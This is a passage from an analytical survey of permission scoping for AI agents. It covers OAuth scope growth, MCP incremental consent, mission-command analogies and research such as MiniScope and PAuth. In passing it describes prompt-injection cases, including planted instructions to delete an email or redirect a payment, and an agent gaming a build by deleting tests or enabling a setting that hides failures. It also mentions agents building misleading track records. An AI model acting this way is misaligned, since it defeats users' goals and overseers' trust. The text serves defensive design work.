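OAuth permissions grow because people notice missing permissions more easily than surplus ones. An agent that lacks `files:write` gets an error the first time it tries to save a file, and someone adds the permission so that work can continue. An agent with permissions it doesn't need completes its task without an error, so nobody has a reason to check the token and remove them.

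Parkinson and colleagues similarly say that excess authority persists because its holders never exercise most of it. They cite a Microsoft analysis in which identities on several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions. The figure comes from a vendor that sells tools for managing such permissions. It also does not prove that the other 99% were unnecessary, since some permissions exist for emergencies or yearly tasks.

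Koishybayev and colleagues found that 99.8% of the GitHub workflows they studied were over-privileged, a figure Parkinson and colleagues also cite. GitHub gives each workflow a temporary token for its repository without showing a user a consent page. The study therefore does not measure OAuth consent, but it shows how much a default can matter.

The researchers used a public archive of GitHub activity from 2019 to July 2021 to find repositories where workflows had been active. They downloaded 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 repositories and checked each file for a `permissions` field, which can replace the default permissions with narrower ones. Only 900 files had one. Workflows had read and write access by default at the time, so the researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged. Of the 900, 62% limited the workflow to read access.

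The figure is weaker evidence of excessive permissions than it seems, for three reasons. GitHub (2021) had introduced the `permissions` field only that April, about three months before the study period ended, so most developers had little time to adopt it. The study also did not observe which permissions each workflow used. Koishybayev and colleagues reasoned that most workflows do not need to change code, which is plausible, but some exist to change it. Their sample may contain more of these than usual, because they found repositories through the events that workflows had created there. The study therefore shows that almost nobody had changed a broad default, but not how many workflows could have run with fewer permissions.

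### Stolen tokens

Unused authority matters when someone else obtains the token. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a chat tool sold by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. The customers had already authorised Drift's access, so the attackers did not need passwords or new consent.

*Security Best Practices* describes how a similar theft could affect an MCP server. A client requests every available scope when it first connects, and its token later leaks through a log file. The thief can immediately use the most powerful tools without triggering another consent page. Revoking the token stops the thief but also interrupts every legitimate workflow that uses it. A single all-purpose scope also makes the investigation harder, because it doesn't show what the user meant to allow for each operation.

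The protocol limits where a stolen token works. Clients must name the MCP server they want a token for, and servers must reject tokens issued for any other server. A token stolen from the file store's client should therefore be useless at the company's payroll server. These rules would not have stopped an attack like the one on Drift's customers, in which the thieves used the tokens at the service that had issued them. In that kind of attack, the damage depends on which scopes the token carries and how quickly someone revokes it.

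### What the remedies fix and what they cost

Each of the main remedies limits one dimension of a grant and creates work for someone.

| Remedy | What it limits | What can stay broad | Who does more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental consent | Scopes granted at the start | Scopes collected along the way | The user, who must approve requests during the task |
| Fine-grained tokens | Operations and repositories | Lifetime | The user, who must choose permissions in advance |
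| Expiry | How long a token works | Everything it allows until then | The user, who must renew access unless a refresh token does so |
| Read-only defaults | Grants that nobody configured | Grants made before the change | Developers whose programs need to write |

GitHub has tried two of these remedies on its own tokens. Its fine-grained personal access tokens offer narrower permissions, but someone has to know which repositories and permissions to select. This is easy for the issue summary, but for the failing build the user may have to guess which repositories the repair will involve, then create another token if the guess was wrong. Very few workflows had a `permissions` field when Koishybayev and colleagues studied them, which suggests that a narrower option has little effect while it is optional, although the field was still new at the time.

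A narrower default limits permissions even for users who never open the settings. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made workflow tokens read-only by default for new organisations and new personal repositories. It did not change existing organisations and repositories, presumably because workflows that needed to write would have failed. That June, GitHub (2023) reported that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access they did not need, though it gave no figure. It also released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions for it. The tool shows developers which permissions go unused, which an ordinary successful run does not, but they still have to act on the recommendation.

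Expiring access tokens offer less protection when the client also has a refresh token. A thief who steals only an access token loses access when it expires, but the client can keep renewing its own access, so the grant continues. Without a refresh token, an agent working overnight may have to stop until its user wakes up and approves the connection again. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents refresh tokens as a way to support such work, since agents may continue long after the user's first interaction. The longer an agent is supposed to work alone, the stronger the practical case for a grant that continues while the user is away.

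### Starting small under the Model Context Protocol

The protocol's current rules, released in July 2026, rely mainly on incremental consent. They could affect many agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits, although this is the company's own figure and repeated automatic downloads can inflate such counts.

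According to *Security Best Practices*, a client should start with a small set of low-risk scopes and request more when it first attempts an operation that needs them. The user then sees each request in context. A request for write access makes more sense just after the user has asked the agent to save a file than on the day the user installed the agent.

The number of permission requests a user sees depends on which scopes the server asks for. It can ask only for the scopes that the current operation needs, add related scopes, or also add any that it expects the client to need soon. Suppose a task involves reading a file, editing it, sharing it and deleting an old copy, and each operation has its own scope. With the narrowest option, the user could face four consent pages. The broadest might require only one, but the agent would have permission to delete files from the start, even if it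 never reached that step. The guidance recommends the middle option. It also tells servers to name all the scopes for a single operation at once, so that the client doesn't have to ask the user repeatedly about the same action.

These rules limit the initial grant but allow it to grow. When a client requests additional scopes, it combines the new ones with all those it has requested before. If Sₙ is the set of scopes in its most recent request and C is the set that the server has just named, the next request is for

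Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ C

This rule can add scopes to the set but never remove them. After a month of varied tasks, the client may have requested as many scopes as a developer would have requested all at once on the first day. The user will have approved each addition but may never have considered whether the agent should hold all of them together.

The rule exists because a server names only the scopes that the current operation needs. If the file agent requested `files:write` alone, its new token might no longer allow it to read the report. Tabata notes that the July version clarified that clients should preserve earlier scopes, and connects this to long tasks that need more privileges as new information appears. The opposite policy lowered Portico's completion rate on real software projects.

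An authorization server can still issue fewer scopes than the client requests, and under the guidance, MCP servers should accept these reduced tokens. A provider could therefore drop scopes that an agent has not used for a month. The provider would need to track scope use, and some agents would lose permissions they were about to need. Their users would then have to return to the consent page.

Many of the rules are also only recommendations. Authorization is optional under the protocol, and clients "should" start with minimal scopes but don't have to. The scheme doesn't cover servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the client. These servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and secrets already on that machine. If the credential there is a classic GitHub token with the "repo" scope, the agent starts with all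 of that token's authority and never has to request more.

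## What does military mission command say about when to delegate broadly?

Incremental consent works only while someone is available to approve the next request. Armies have long had to plan for officers who lose contact with headquarters just as events make their orders obsolete. Many have adopted mission command, in which a superior tells a subordinate what to achieve, why it matters and which limits apply, and the subordinate decides how to do it. This authority allows a broad range of operations but only for one mission, so it is more like a wide session scope than a blanket mandate.

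The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) bases its approach to command on the uncertainty of war. Officers at the front often understand a battle better than headquarters does, and no one person can keep up with all the decisions that combat requires. The case for broad delegation is therefore strongest when the subordinate has the better information and waiting for instructions would do harm. A coding agent often has better information than its user, because it has just read the error messages and the user has not. But waiting usually does far less harm in its case than it does for a soldier under fire.

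### From Prussia to the U.S. Army

The German name for the approach is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that commanders could not rely on any plan beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted them to issue only the most essential orders, and warned that those who kept intervening would take on more work than they could do. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888.

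Historians dispute parts of this account. Stephan Leistenschneider dates the origins to Prussian reforms after 1858, and finds that the approach prevailed among German officers only after they studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. Practice was also uneven. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles attacked the Austrians early and without authorisation, and came close to disaster before a second Prussian army arrived. Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions of the Second World War, found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception. A German training document of 1944 put departures from orders at about 5%. That figure does not fit the popular picture of an army that relied on improvisation, but it is compatible with mission command, since an officer who may choose the method seldom needs to depart from the order.

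The U.S. Army began adopting the language of mission command in the 1980s. By 2012 it was using the term for a philosophy, a staff function and a system. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) presents the 2019 manual as a revision based on lessons learned since then. The manual brought back "command and control" as the general term and made mission command one approach to it. Under that approach, decentralisation should be "appropriate to the situation", so an officer can follow the doctrine and still keep tight control.

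The 2019 edition was probably still current in March 2026, though the evidence is weak. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026) lists it without a successor, but the table is an unofficial draft from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa. The U.S. Army published new warfighting guidance, *How the Army Fights* (2026), in October. According to its foreword, constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time for decisions, which strengthens one of the old reasons for letting subordinates decide.

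### What an order contains

A mission order emphasises the result and leaves the method open. Its most important part is the commander's intent, a short paragraph that can cover the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the end state (the conditions that should exist afterwards). The U.S. Army expects commanders to write this paragraph themselves, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

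The order then assigns each unit a task, stating who does what, when, where and why. Constraints limit how the unit may do it. Control measures coordinate units, for example by drawing a boundary between them or marking a line both can refer to if the plan changes. Commanders also list the few pieces of information they need immediately because a decision depends on them.

A user could write such an order for the GitHub assistant when the build fails:

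| Part | Order to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Intent | The team needs to release on Friday and to trust its tests. The work is finished when the main branch builds, every existing test still runs and all colleagues' changes are still there. |
| Task | Find out why the build fails and propose a repair by 5 p.m. on Thursday. |
| Constraints | Work only in this repository. Use only the token supplied for this task. Do not release anything. |
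| Control measures | Make changes on a separate branch. A maintainer decides whether to merge them. Ask before editing the deployment settings. |
| Report at once | Any sign of a leaked password, or a cause that lies in another repository. |
| Resources | A token that can read and write code in this repository and expires on Friday. |

The intent matters if the assistant notices that it could make the build pass by deleting the failing test. None of the constraints forbids this, but it would defeat the stated purpose.

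Most of the order is a statement of scope, and experiments are needed to show how far such statements restrain an agent. The token enforces part of the order because it can't open other private repositories. GitHub can enforce another part through branch protection, a setting that can require a person's approval before changes reach the main branch. The order doesn't prevent the assistant from using a different credential it finds on the user's machine.

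### When commanders loosen control

The U.S. Army names seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Competence, trust and shared understanding take time to build, so commanders need to develop them before an operation begins. Soldiers gain competence through training and assignments, and their commanders keep reassessing it. Trust grows from shared experience. But units that have never met have to assume a basic level of competence in each other because they have learned the same doctrine.

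Shared understanding fades as circumstances change, and commanders cannot assume that it exists. One of the manual's examples shows how to check it. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army under Johnston and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Six days later, Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies and would not let side issues distract him. Grant could see from this reply that Sherman understood how his campaign served the wider one.

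A user could run a similar check by asking an agent for its plan before giving it write access. The user might learn, for instance, that the agent intends to upgrade a library when the team can't risk an upgrade before Friday.

Commanders should give subordinates as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk allows. The manual lists considerations that bear on this, though it offers no formula for weighing them. Several have a counterpart in the assistant's work:

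| Consideration | Reason for tighter control in an army | Reason for tighter control of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation | Several units must act in a precise order | Several agents are editing the same files |
| Risk | An error could cost many lives | A change reaches customers immediately |
| Legal and ethical ambiguity | The lawful course is unclear | The error logs contain personal data |
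| Training | The unit has not practised the task | Nobody has tested the model on this kind of code |
| Trust | The commander has seen little of the unit's work | The team has no record of earlier repairs |
| Shared understanding | The unit may not know the purpose | The request does not explain why the build matters |

Commanders who delegate also identify decisions that only they may make, and they should provide the resources that a task needs. They stay fully responsible for what their subordinates do with delegated authority.

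Disciplined initiative is the duty to depart from an order that no longer suits the situation. Subordinates should first consider whether departing from the order serves the commander's intent and whether the benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the wider operation. They should contact the commander if there is time. Under the doctrine, if they are unsure whether to ask or act and the opportunity may vanish, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

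That preference for action reflects the harm that delay can do in battle. The GitHub assistant has more reason to ask, since a failing build can usually wait until morning and a message to the user will normally get through. Acting would make more sense for an agent that has to contain a computer intrusion while data is leaving the network.

### Tight and loose control in one operation

Armies vary how broadly they delegate authority within a single operation. An air assault needs precise coordination during the flight and landing, but much less during the ground fighting that follows. River crossings and breaches of enemy obstacles also need tight control, while junior leaders have more room to decide during a pursuit.

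The U.S. Army illustrates the point with the German attack on France in May 1940. Long columns had to cross the Ardennes on a few roads, following a complex timetable. Some commanders resented their assigned routes and let march discipline slip, which could have disrupted the whole movement. On the second day, General von Kleist blamed the trouble on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty if conditions worsened. Once the troops were fighting at close quarters at the Meuse, the German army expected its officers to show initiative continuously.

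On a crowded road, one unit's decision changes what every unit behind it can do. The main branch of a repository is a similar shared resource, since a bad change there can stop everyone's work. An agent can safely have much more freedom on a separate branch, where its mistakes affect only its own copy of the code.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air defence units use three formal weapons control statuses to vary crews' authority to fire. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

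A crew may attack an unidentified aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Software that controls agents needs a similar default for tool calls that its rules don't mention. If it blocks only the actions on a forbidden list, it allows those calls, as weapons free would. An approved list works more like weapons tight, and per-action tickets are closest to weapons hold. In the CapScope experiment, a forbidden list gave almost no protection against planted instructions.

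A commander can change the status quickly without rewriting anyone's mission, and can set different statuses for different kinds of aircraft, such as helicopters and jets. A team could likewise let an agent edit code freely during the week but require a ticket for every edit on release day.

Even under weapons hold, crews may defend themselves. The nearest equivalent for an agent is standing permission to make things safer, for example by stopping a job it started or giving up its own token. An agent that needed a ticket for these actions might have to leave a faulty job running while it waited.

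### Command by negation

Navies often use a looser arrangement called command by negation, in which a subordinate reports an intended action and goes ahead unless the superior objects. U.S. Navy officers mark such reports UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed". The practice spread in the 1980s, when satellites, airborne radar and better networks began giving task force commanders more information than one person could act on. The U.S. Army similarly asks subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander specifically refuses.

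If a user objects to one of an agent's thirty actions, per-action tickets require the user to answer thirty requests, while command by negation requires only one answer. The user still has to read all thirty reports for command by negation to offer any protection.

Silence can mean that the superior agrees or that nobody has read the message. This ambiguity is a bigger problem with agents, because a ship takes time to change course but an agent can act within a second of reporting, so the software has to impose a waiting period. A maintainer has a fair chance to object if the assistant announces at 2 p.m. that it will merge its repair at 4 p.m., but almost none if it gives the same two hours' notice at 2 a.m. Command by negation therefore suits actions that someone can undo the next day, such as merging a small change, better than actions like deleting a repository.

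The report must also be accurate, but an agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe its next step in harmless terms. The surrounding software could instead generate the report from the tool call itself, including the exact files and recipients.

### Why armies return to detailed control

Armies that profess mission command often fail to practise it. General Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, concedes in the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders partly blame mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead.

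Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) compares the American, British and Israeli armies and explains the gap between doctrine and practice largely through their cultures. The U.S. Army had a long managerial tradition of centralised planning and measurement, which persisted after the manuals changed. The Israeli army, by contrast, valued improvisation and junior initiative long before mission command became a fashionable term. Those habits came under strain during years of policing in the occupied territories, where a small incident could have political consequences and senior officers could follow minor operations closely. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli critics complained of unclear orders and of commanders who directed the fighting from screens in the rear.

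The Swedish army shows a similar contrast. In Bosnia in the 1990s, officers of a Swedish-led battalion disregarded orders that they thought conflicted with their mission to protect civilians. In a 2020 study of Swedish company commanders, Niklas Nilsson found administrative demands that did not fit the doctrine and little tolerance for failure. Søren Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) found that senior NATO officers interpreted mission command differently from one another, and that exercises tended to focus on compliance.

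Better communications can also lead commanders to delegate less, because commanders who answer for every error have strong reasons to intervene when they can watch every move. German officers were already debating between the world wars whether radio made independence less necessary, and Sigg found that improved communications later helped German commanders supervise their subordinates closely.

Organisations that deploy agents have the same reasons, and they can log every tool call. After one serious mistake, a manager may well demand approval for everything the agent does, whatever the organisation's policy on autonomy.

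### How far the analogy holds

Even trained officers find it difficult to act on someone else's intent. Lawrence Shattuck and David Woods (2000) gave company commanders an order that included their battalion commander's intent, then changed the situation. The company commanders' actions matched what the battalion commander intended in only 34% of cases. Some of the other actions may have been sensible, because two officers can serve the same purpose in different ways. Even so, commanders can't assume that a clear statement of intent will produce the decision they expect.

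Agents lack some of the advantages officers have. Officers have usually studied the same doctrine and trained with the people they command. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about software, but it may have no information about a particular team's habits or which shortcuts its members consider unacceptable. A new version of the model may also interpret the same order differently, so users' trust in the old version may not be justified for the new one.

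Superiors can question an agent before and after it acts, as they can an officer, but the agent's answer may not reveal why it acted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match its internal state. An agent that restates its order well therefore gives weaker evidence of understanding than Sherman gave Grant in his letter.

Officers can also lose their careers or face a court martial, while an agent faces no comparable consequences. This weakens deterrence, but someone can still be held responsible. Under the Army's doctrine, commanders remain answerable when they delegate, and an organisation can apply the same rule to whoever deploys an agent.

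Armies have no real equivalent to running many copies of one subordinate. Suppose that n = 100 agents receive similar orders and each has a probability p = 0.05 of misreading them. On average, five will do so, whether or not the agents are alike. How much the number varies around that average depends on ρ, the correlation between any two agents' errors:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2, so a dozen misreadings would be rare. If all the copies read every order the same way, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 22. Usually none misreads the order, but one time in twenty all 100 do. Real copies probably fall between these extremes, because they work with different files and their output varies. A broad grant that seems acceptable for one agent can therefore carry a much larger risk of simultaneous failure when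 an organisation gives it to a hundred.

Shared training can make officers' errors correlate too. French doctrine in 1940 assumed good communications and an enemy as deliberate as the French army, and it served officers at every level badly once the Germans moved faster. One advantage of using copies of an AI agent is that testing one reveals something about all of them, and a single correction can reach them all.

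*Intelligent AI Delegation* draws on research about civilian organisations rather than armies. It starts from the principal-agent problem, in which the person doing the work has different aims from the person who assigned it. Economists model this conflict in the theory of optimal delegation. Most current AI agents arguably have no hidden aims, but they can still pursue a badly specified goal in a way that their users would reject.

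Another borrowed idea is the authority gradient, an aviation term for differences in rank or experience large enough to impede communication. A junior pilot may notice an error and keep quiet, and an agent made too agreeable by its training may similarly carry out a mistaken request. Mission command depends on subordinates who report bad news and recognise when an order no longer makes sense, so an agent that rarely objects is poorly suited to it.

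The paper also uses the concept of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking them over. Following instructions this way becomes more dangerous when one agent delegates to another, because each may pass along a slightly distorted request without questioning it. The paper proposes that agents stop and ask when a request breaks no rule but is unclear in its context. An orchestrator could also adapt the Army's practice of explaining intent two levels down by giving every agent the user's original purpose along with its subtask, so that each agent can compare its instructions with that purpose.

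The paper draws on research into span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and raises the question of how many agents a person can oversee with an acceptable error rate. Contingency theory holds that no organisational structure is best everywhere, so the paper concludes that oversight should vary with the task. Fixed checks suit stable conditions, while uncertain work needs people to step in when a problem arises. Agents with a good record would receive more freedom, and those with little record would face spending caps and mandatory oversight. However, an agent could build a misleading record by accepting only easy tasks. The paper does not test any of these design proposals.

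Stating intent is still worthwhile despite these differences, because no list of rules covers every situation. The Army's 1905 field regulations advised that an order should stress the object and leave the means open when its writer cannot foresee the circumstances. Suppose the GitHub assistant finds a setting that reports the build as successful even when tests fail. Turning it on would break none of the order's constraints, and every existing test would still run. But it would be wrong, because the team could no longer trust its tests, and the assistant can work that out only from the stated purpose. If the assistant misjudges the purpose and changes the setting, branch protection keeps the change out of the main branch until a maintainer has looked at it.

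## Can the authority a task needs be worked out in advance?

The mission order for the failing build came with a token that let the agent read and write code in one repository until Friday. Someone had to estimate beforehand that this would be enough. Every session scope depends on an estimate like this. The agent has more authority than it needs for the whole session if the estimate is too generous, and gets stuck partway or has to come back and ask if it is too tight. CapScope's preflight step produced one such estimate, and Bouras and colleagues traced two failed repairs to edit rights that it had left out.

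The same tool can need different authority for different requests. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agent skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. One of its examples is a skill that analyses a repository, collects details of the user's machine and sends the report to an outside address. The collecting and sending are appropriate if the user asked for a shared report that includes the machine's settings, but excessive if they only wanted a local summary of risky changes. Wu and colleagues test whether an action is necessary by rerunning the task without it and checking whether the user still gets what they asked for. They found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. A fixed list of permissions for each skill or job can't account for differences between requests, so an estimate of the authority needed has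 to consider the particular request.

### Predicting permissions from the task text

One way to work out a task's permissions in advance is to train a model to predict them from the task description. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using an invented company with six departments. The 600 tasks come from a dataset Noyan had introduced earlier in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. A language model wrote the tasks and labelled each with the minimum permissions it needed, from a list of 15 such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. Independent expert labels agreed closely with the language model's.

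Noyan weighted the permissions by risk. Four count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1, so an agent with all of them has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Two filters then reduce this exposure. The role ceiling is a fixed list of the permissions each department may ever use. The classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, estimates the probability that a task needs each permission. A permission passes this filter if its probability is above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions. An agent receives only the permissions that pass both filters.

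On the 100 tasks held out for testing, the role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Noyan interprets the gap as the extra exposure that comes from assigning authority by role. Companies accepted that exposure with employees because nobody had time to reset a person's permissions before every task. An agent's task already arrives as text, so a program can reset the agent's permissions almost instantly.

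Granting all 15 permissions is an easy baseline to beat, since few companies would give a finance agent everything an engineering agent has. The role ceilings are a fairer baseline, and the classifier also removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under them.

The bigger problem is that the measure counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. Suppose a task needs one 3-point permission and one 2-point permission. A perfect grant removes 26 of the 31 points, or 84%. A grant that wrongly leaves out the 3-point permission scores higher, removing 29 points, or 94%, even though the task fails.

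Noyan's classifier withheld at least one needed permission (an under-grant) in 21% of tasks, and adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%. Before running the experiments, Noyan had decided that the system should be used to enforce permissions in a company only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a permission they needed and precision was at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions. The table compares the trained classifier with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received six examples and no special training. Where there are three thresholds, they run from the riskiest permissions to the safest.

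| Model and thresholds | Tasks missing a needed permission | Mean excess exposure, in points | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, 0.8 throughout | 27% | 0.42 | 0.941 |
| Trained classifier, 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.53 | 0.915 |
| Trained classifier, 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.97 | 0.832 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.8 throughout | 22% | 0.67 | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 11% | 1.12 | 0.842 |
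| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 10% | 2.88 | 0.697 |

Lowering the thresholds reduces under-grants and increases over-grants. Noyan prefers to err towards under-grants, because an attacker can exploit an extra permission but not a missing one. That is sensible for a single task, but in a company where one task in five stalls, people would probably start looking for ways around the classifier or persuade someone to give agents their old broad credentials back.

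Noyan argues that a better classifier would not help much, because some of the 15 permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database, which accounted for a quarter of all over-grants, covers both harmless and confidential tables, so even a perfect prediction would often grant too much. Splitting it by the sensitivity of the data would help, but this remedy applies mainly to over-grants. The under-grants were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, and Noyan found no simple rule that would remove enough of them.

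Some limits work badly when applied in advance. Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading the database and sending web requests, which together would let an agent leak data. These rules changed nothing when the classifier was in place. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to whole departments' permissions, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which would never have used both actions in a forbidden pair. Checking only when an agent attempted the second action would have let those 56 proceed, although Noyan has not tested such a check.

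These figures come from a synthetic company and synthetic tasks, with the same six departments in training and testing. Real requests are likely to be messier. With only 100 test tasks, the 21% could easily be off by eight percentage points either way. All the tasks were also legitimate, and Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much authority if an attacker can alter the task description it reads.

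### Both errors at once

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the problem is harder than the single trade-off between caution and generosity that Noyan's thresholds suggest. They gave models 120 realistic terminal tasks, each with an instruction and a computer environment to inspect, and asked for a policy stating which files the agent could read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct permissions, and programs checked whether the task and various attacks succeeded under each policy.

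Frontier models often left out permissions the task needed and granted others it never used, some of them sensitive. Making a model more cautious or more generous overall would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. More reasoning time made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake. Some wrote broad policies that left sensitive files exposed, while others wrote tight policies that broke the task.

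Yan and colleagues think the difficulty comes from asking a model, in a single answer, both to find everything the task needs and to reject everything it doesn't. They had models do these separately. A model first worked through the task without carrying it out and drafted a broad policy that covered each step. It then checked whether each entry in the draft had a basis in the task and whether it was sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model tested.

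Training is another option, but good examples are hard to find. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a record of a successful task shows which files an agent opened but not which ones it needed. The paper instead uses written procedures from agent skills, which often state the tools and files each step requires. It generates tasks from these procedures, has a stronger model carry them out, and trains smaller models on 2,871 of the results. The training examples leave out the procedures, so the smaller models have to infer permissions from the task alone.

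The trained models were then tested as coordinators that set permissions for other agents. For the larger of the two models, precision rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tool permissions and from 35.4% to 59.5% for file permissions. Its task completion rate also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%. The increase in both measures is encouraging because cutting permissions indiscriminately would have raised precision but reduced the number of completed tasks. However, about 40% of the file access it granted was unnecessary.

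### Computing scopes from a plan

If an agent first lists the API methods it intends to call, ordinary code can look up which permissions allow them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with the scope tables that services publish for OAuth.

The lookup is complicated because several scopes can allow the same method, as happens with 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar. Suppose a plan contains two calls. Scope A allows the first call and three other methods, scope B allows the second call and three different ones, and scope C allows both calls and four others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately gives the agent A and B, which together allow eight methods, while C alone would allow only six.

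MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. Let xᵥ be 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(v) be the number of methods the scope allows. The program finds the selection that minimises

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

while ensuring that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. If the user has granted some scopes already, MiniScope keeps those and finds the cheapest addition. The user then approves the new scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them. MiniScope holds the user's real credentials itself and checks each of the agent's calls against the approved scopes.

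Zhu and colleagues gave the same tables and plans to five language models. The three proprietary ones, including GPT-5, found the best answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open ones did so in 20% to 34%. A solver gives the exact answer and added only 1% to 6% to the running time, so there is little reason to use a model for this step, even though newer models would presumably do better.

The researchers also used the solver to check commercial products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when its tools needed only 32. The connector was advertised as read-only, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete emails. An organisation could run the same check on any agent with a fixed set of tools and a published scope table.

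MiniScope finds the smallest authority the agent's plan needs, which may not be what the user's task needs. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly determines that the plan now needs full access to Gmail. Only the user can notice that replying to an email shouldn't require full access. MiniScope also can't restrict an agent more finely than the scopes allow, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone.

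### Deriving limits from the wording of the request

In March 2026, Sharma and colleagues proposed PAuth, which addresses both weaknesses. It derives permission from the user's request instead of the agent's plan, and it limits the details of each call, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. The user submits a task, and each service independently determines which calls the task implies.

Consider a user who tells an agent: "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The process runs as follows:

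1. The user's software signs the text so that the agent cannot change it. Both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program, using the list of available tools. The model sees nothing except the request and that list, so text planted elsewhere cannot influence it.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to the parts that affect the bank's own tools. The result is called a slice. Chase's slice permits one transfer, from the user's account to Citi, for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, provided that the balance exceeds $1,000.
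4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", a record that ties the number to the request that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 and makes the payment.

If a planted instruction leads the agent to request $301, or to send the $300 to someone called John, the call doesn't match the slice. Chase then asks the user whether to make that specific payment. With a balance of $900, any transfer would trigger the same question. Nobody had to know the amount in advance, because the grant contains a formula for it. The user also doesn't have to approve each intermediate step.

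The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel, office and shopping services. (Their benchmark, AuthBench, is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped every one and referred it to the user. This follows fairly directly from its design, which accepts only exact matches, so the number of legitimate tasks it allowed is more informative.

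When the researchers rewrote vague requests to be fully specific, PAuth completed all 100 tasks without asking the user anything. With the original wording, it completed 71. One of the other 29 tasks was to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels". The details were in a message from Bob to Alice. The rewritten request included her name, email address and the two channels. An agent can look up such details and propose the rewritten request, but the user has to check it carefully before signing.

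PAuth therefore works well only when the request determines the result, leaving nothing to the agent's judgement. If a value depends on a language model's interpretation, the slice contains a placeholder that no actual value can match, and the service has to ask the user. For a request like "Fix the failing build", the service would have to ask at almost every edit, because nobody can calculate the correct code from the request.

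Sharma and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. They argue that translation errors are mostly harmless, since a wrong slice will usually block a legitimate call and is very unlikely to match an attacker's call. This is convincing for random errors and for attacks, but less so when the agent and the service use similar models that misread a request in the same way, because the mistaken call would then match the mistaken slice. Surapani and colleagues also warn that a manipulated prompt could produce a slice broader than the user intended. No method of this kind can derive a limit that the user had in mind but never wrote down.

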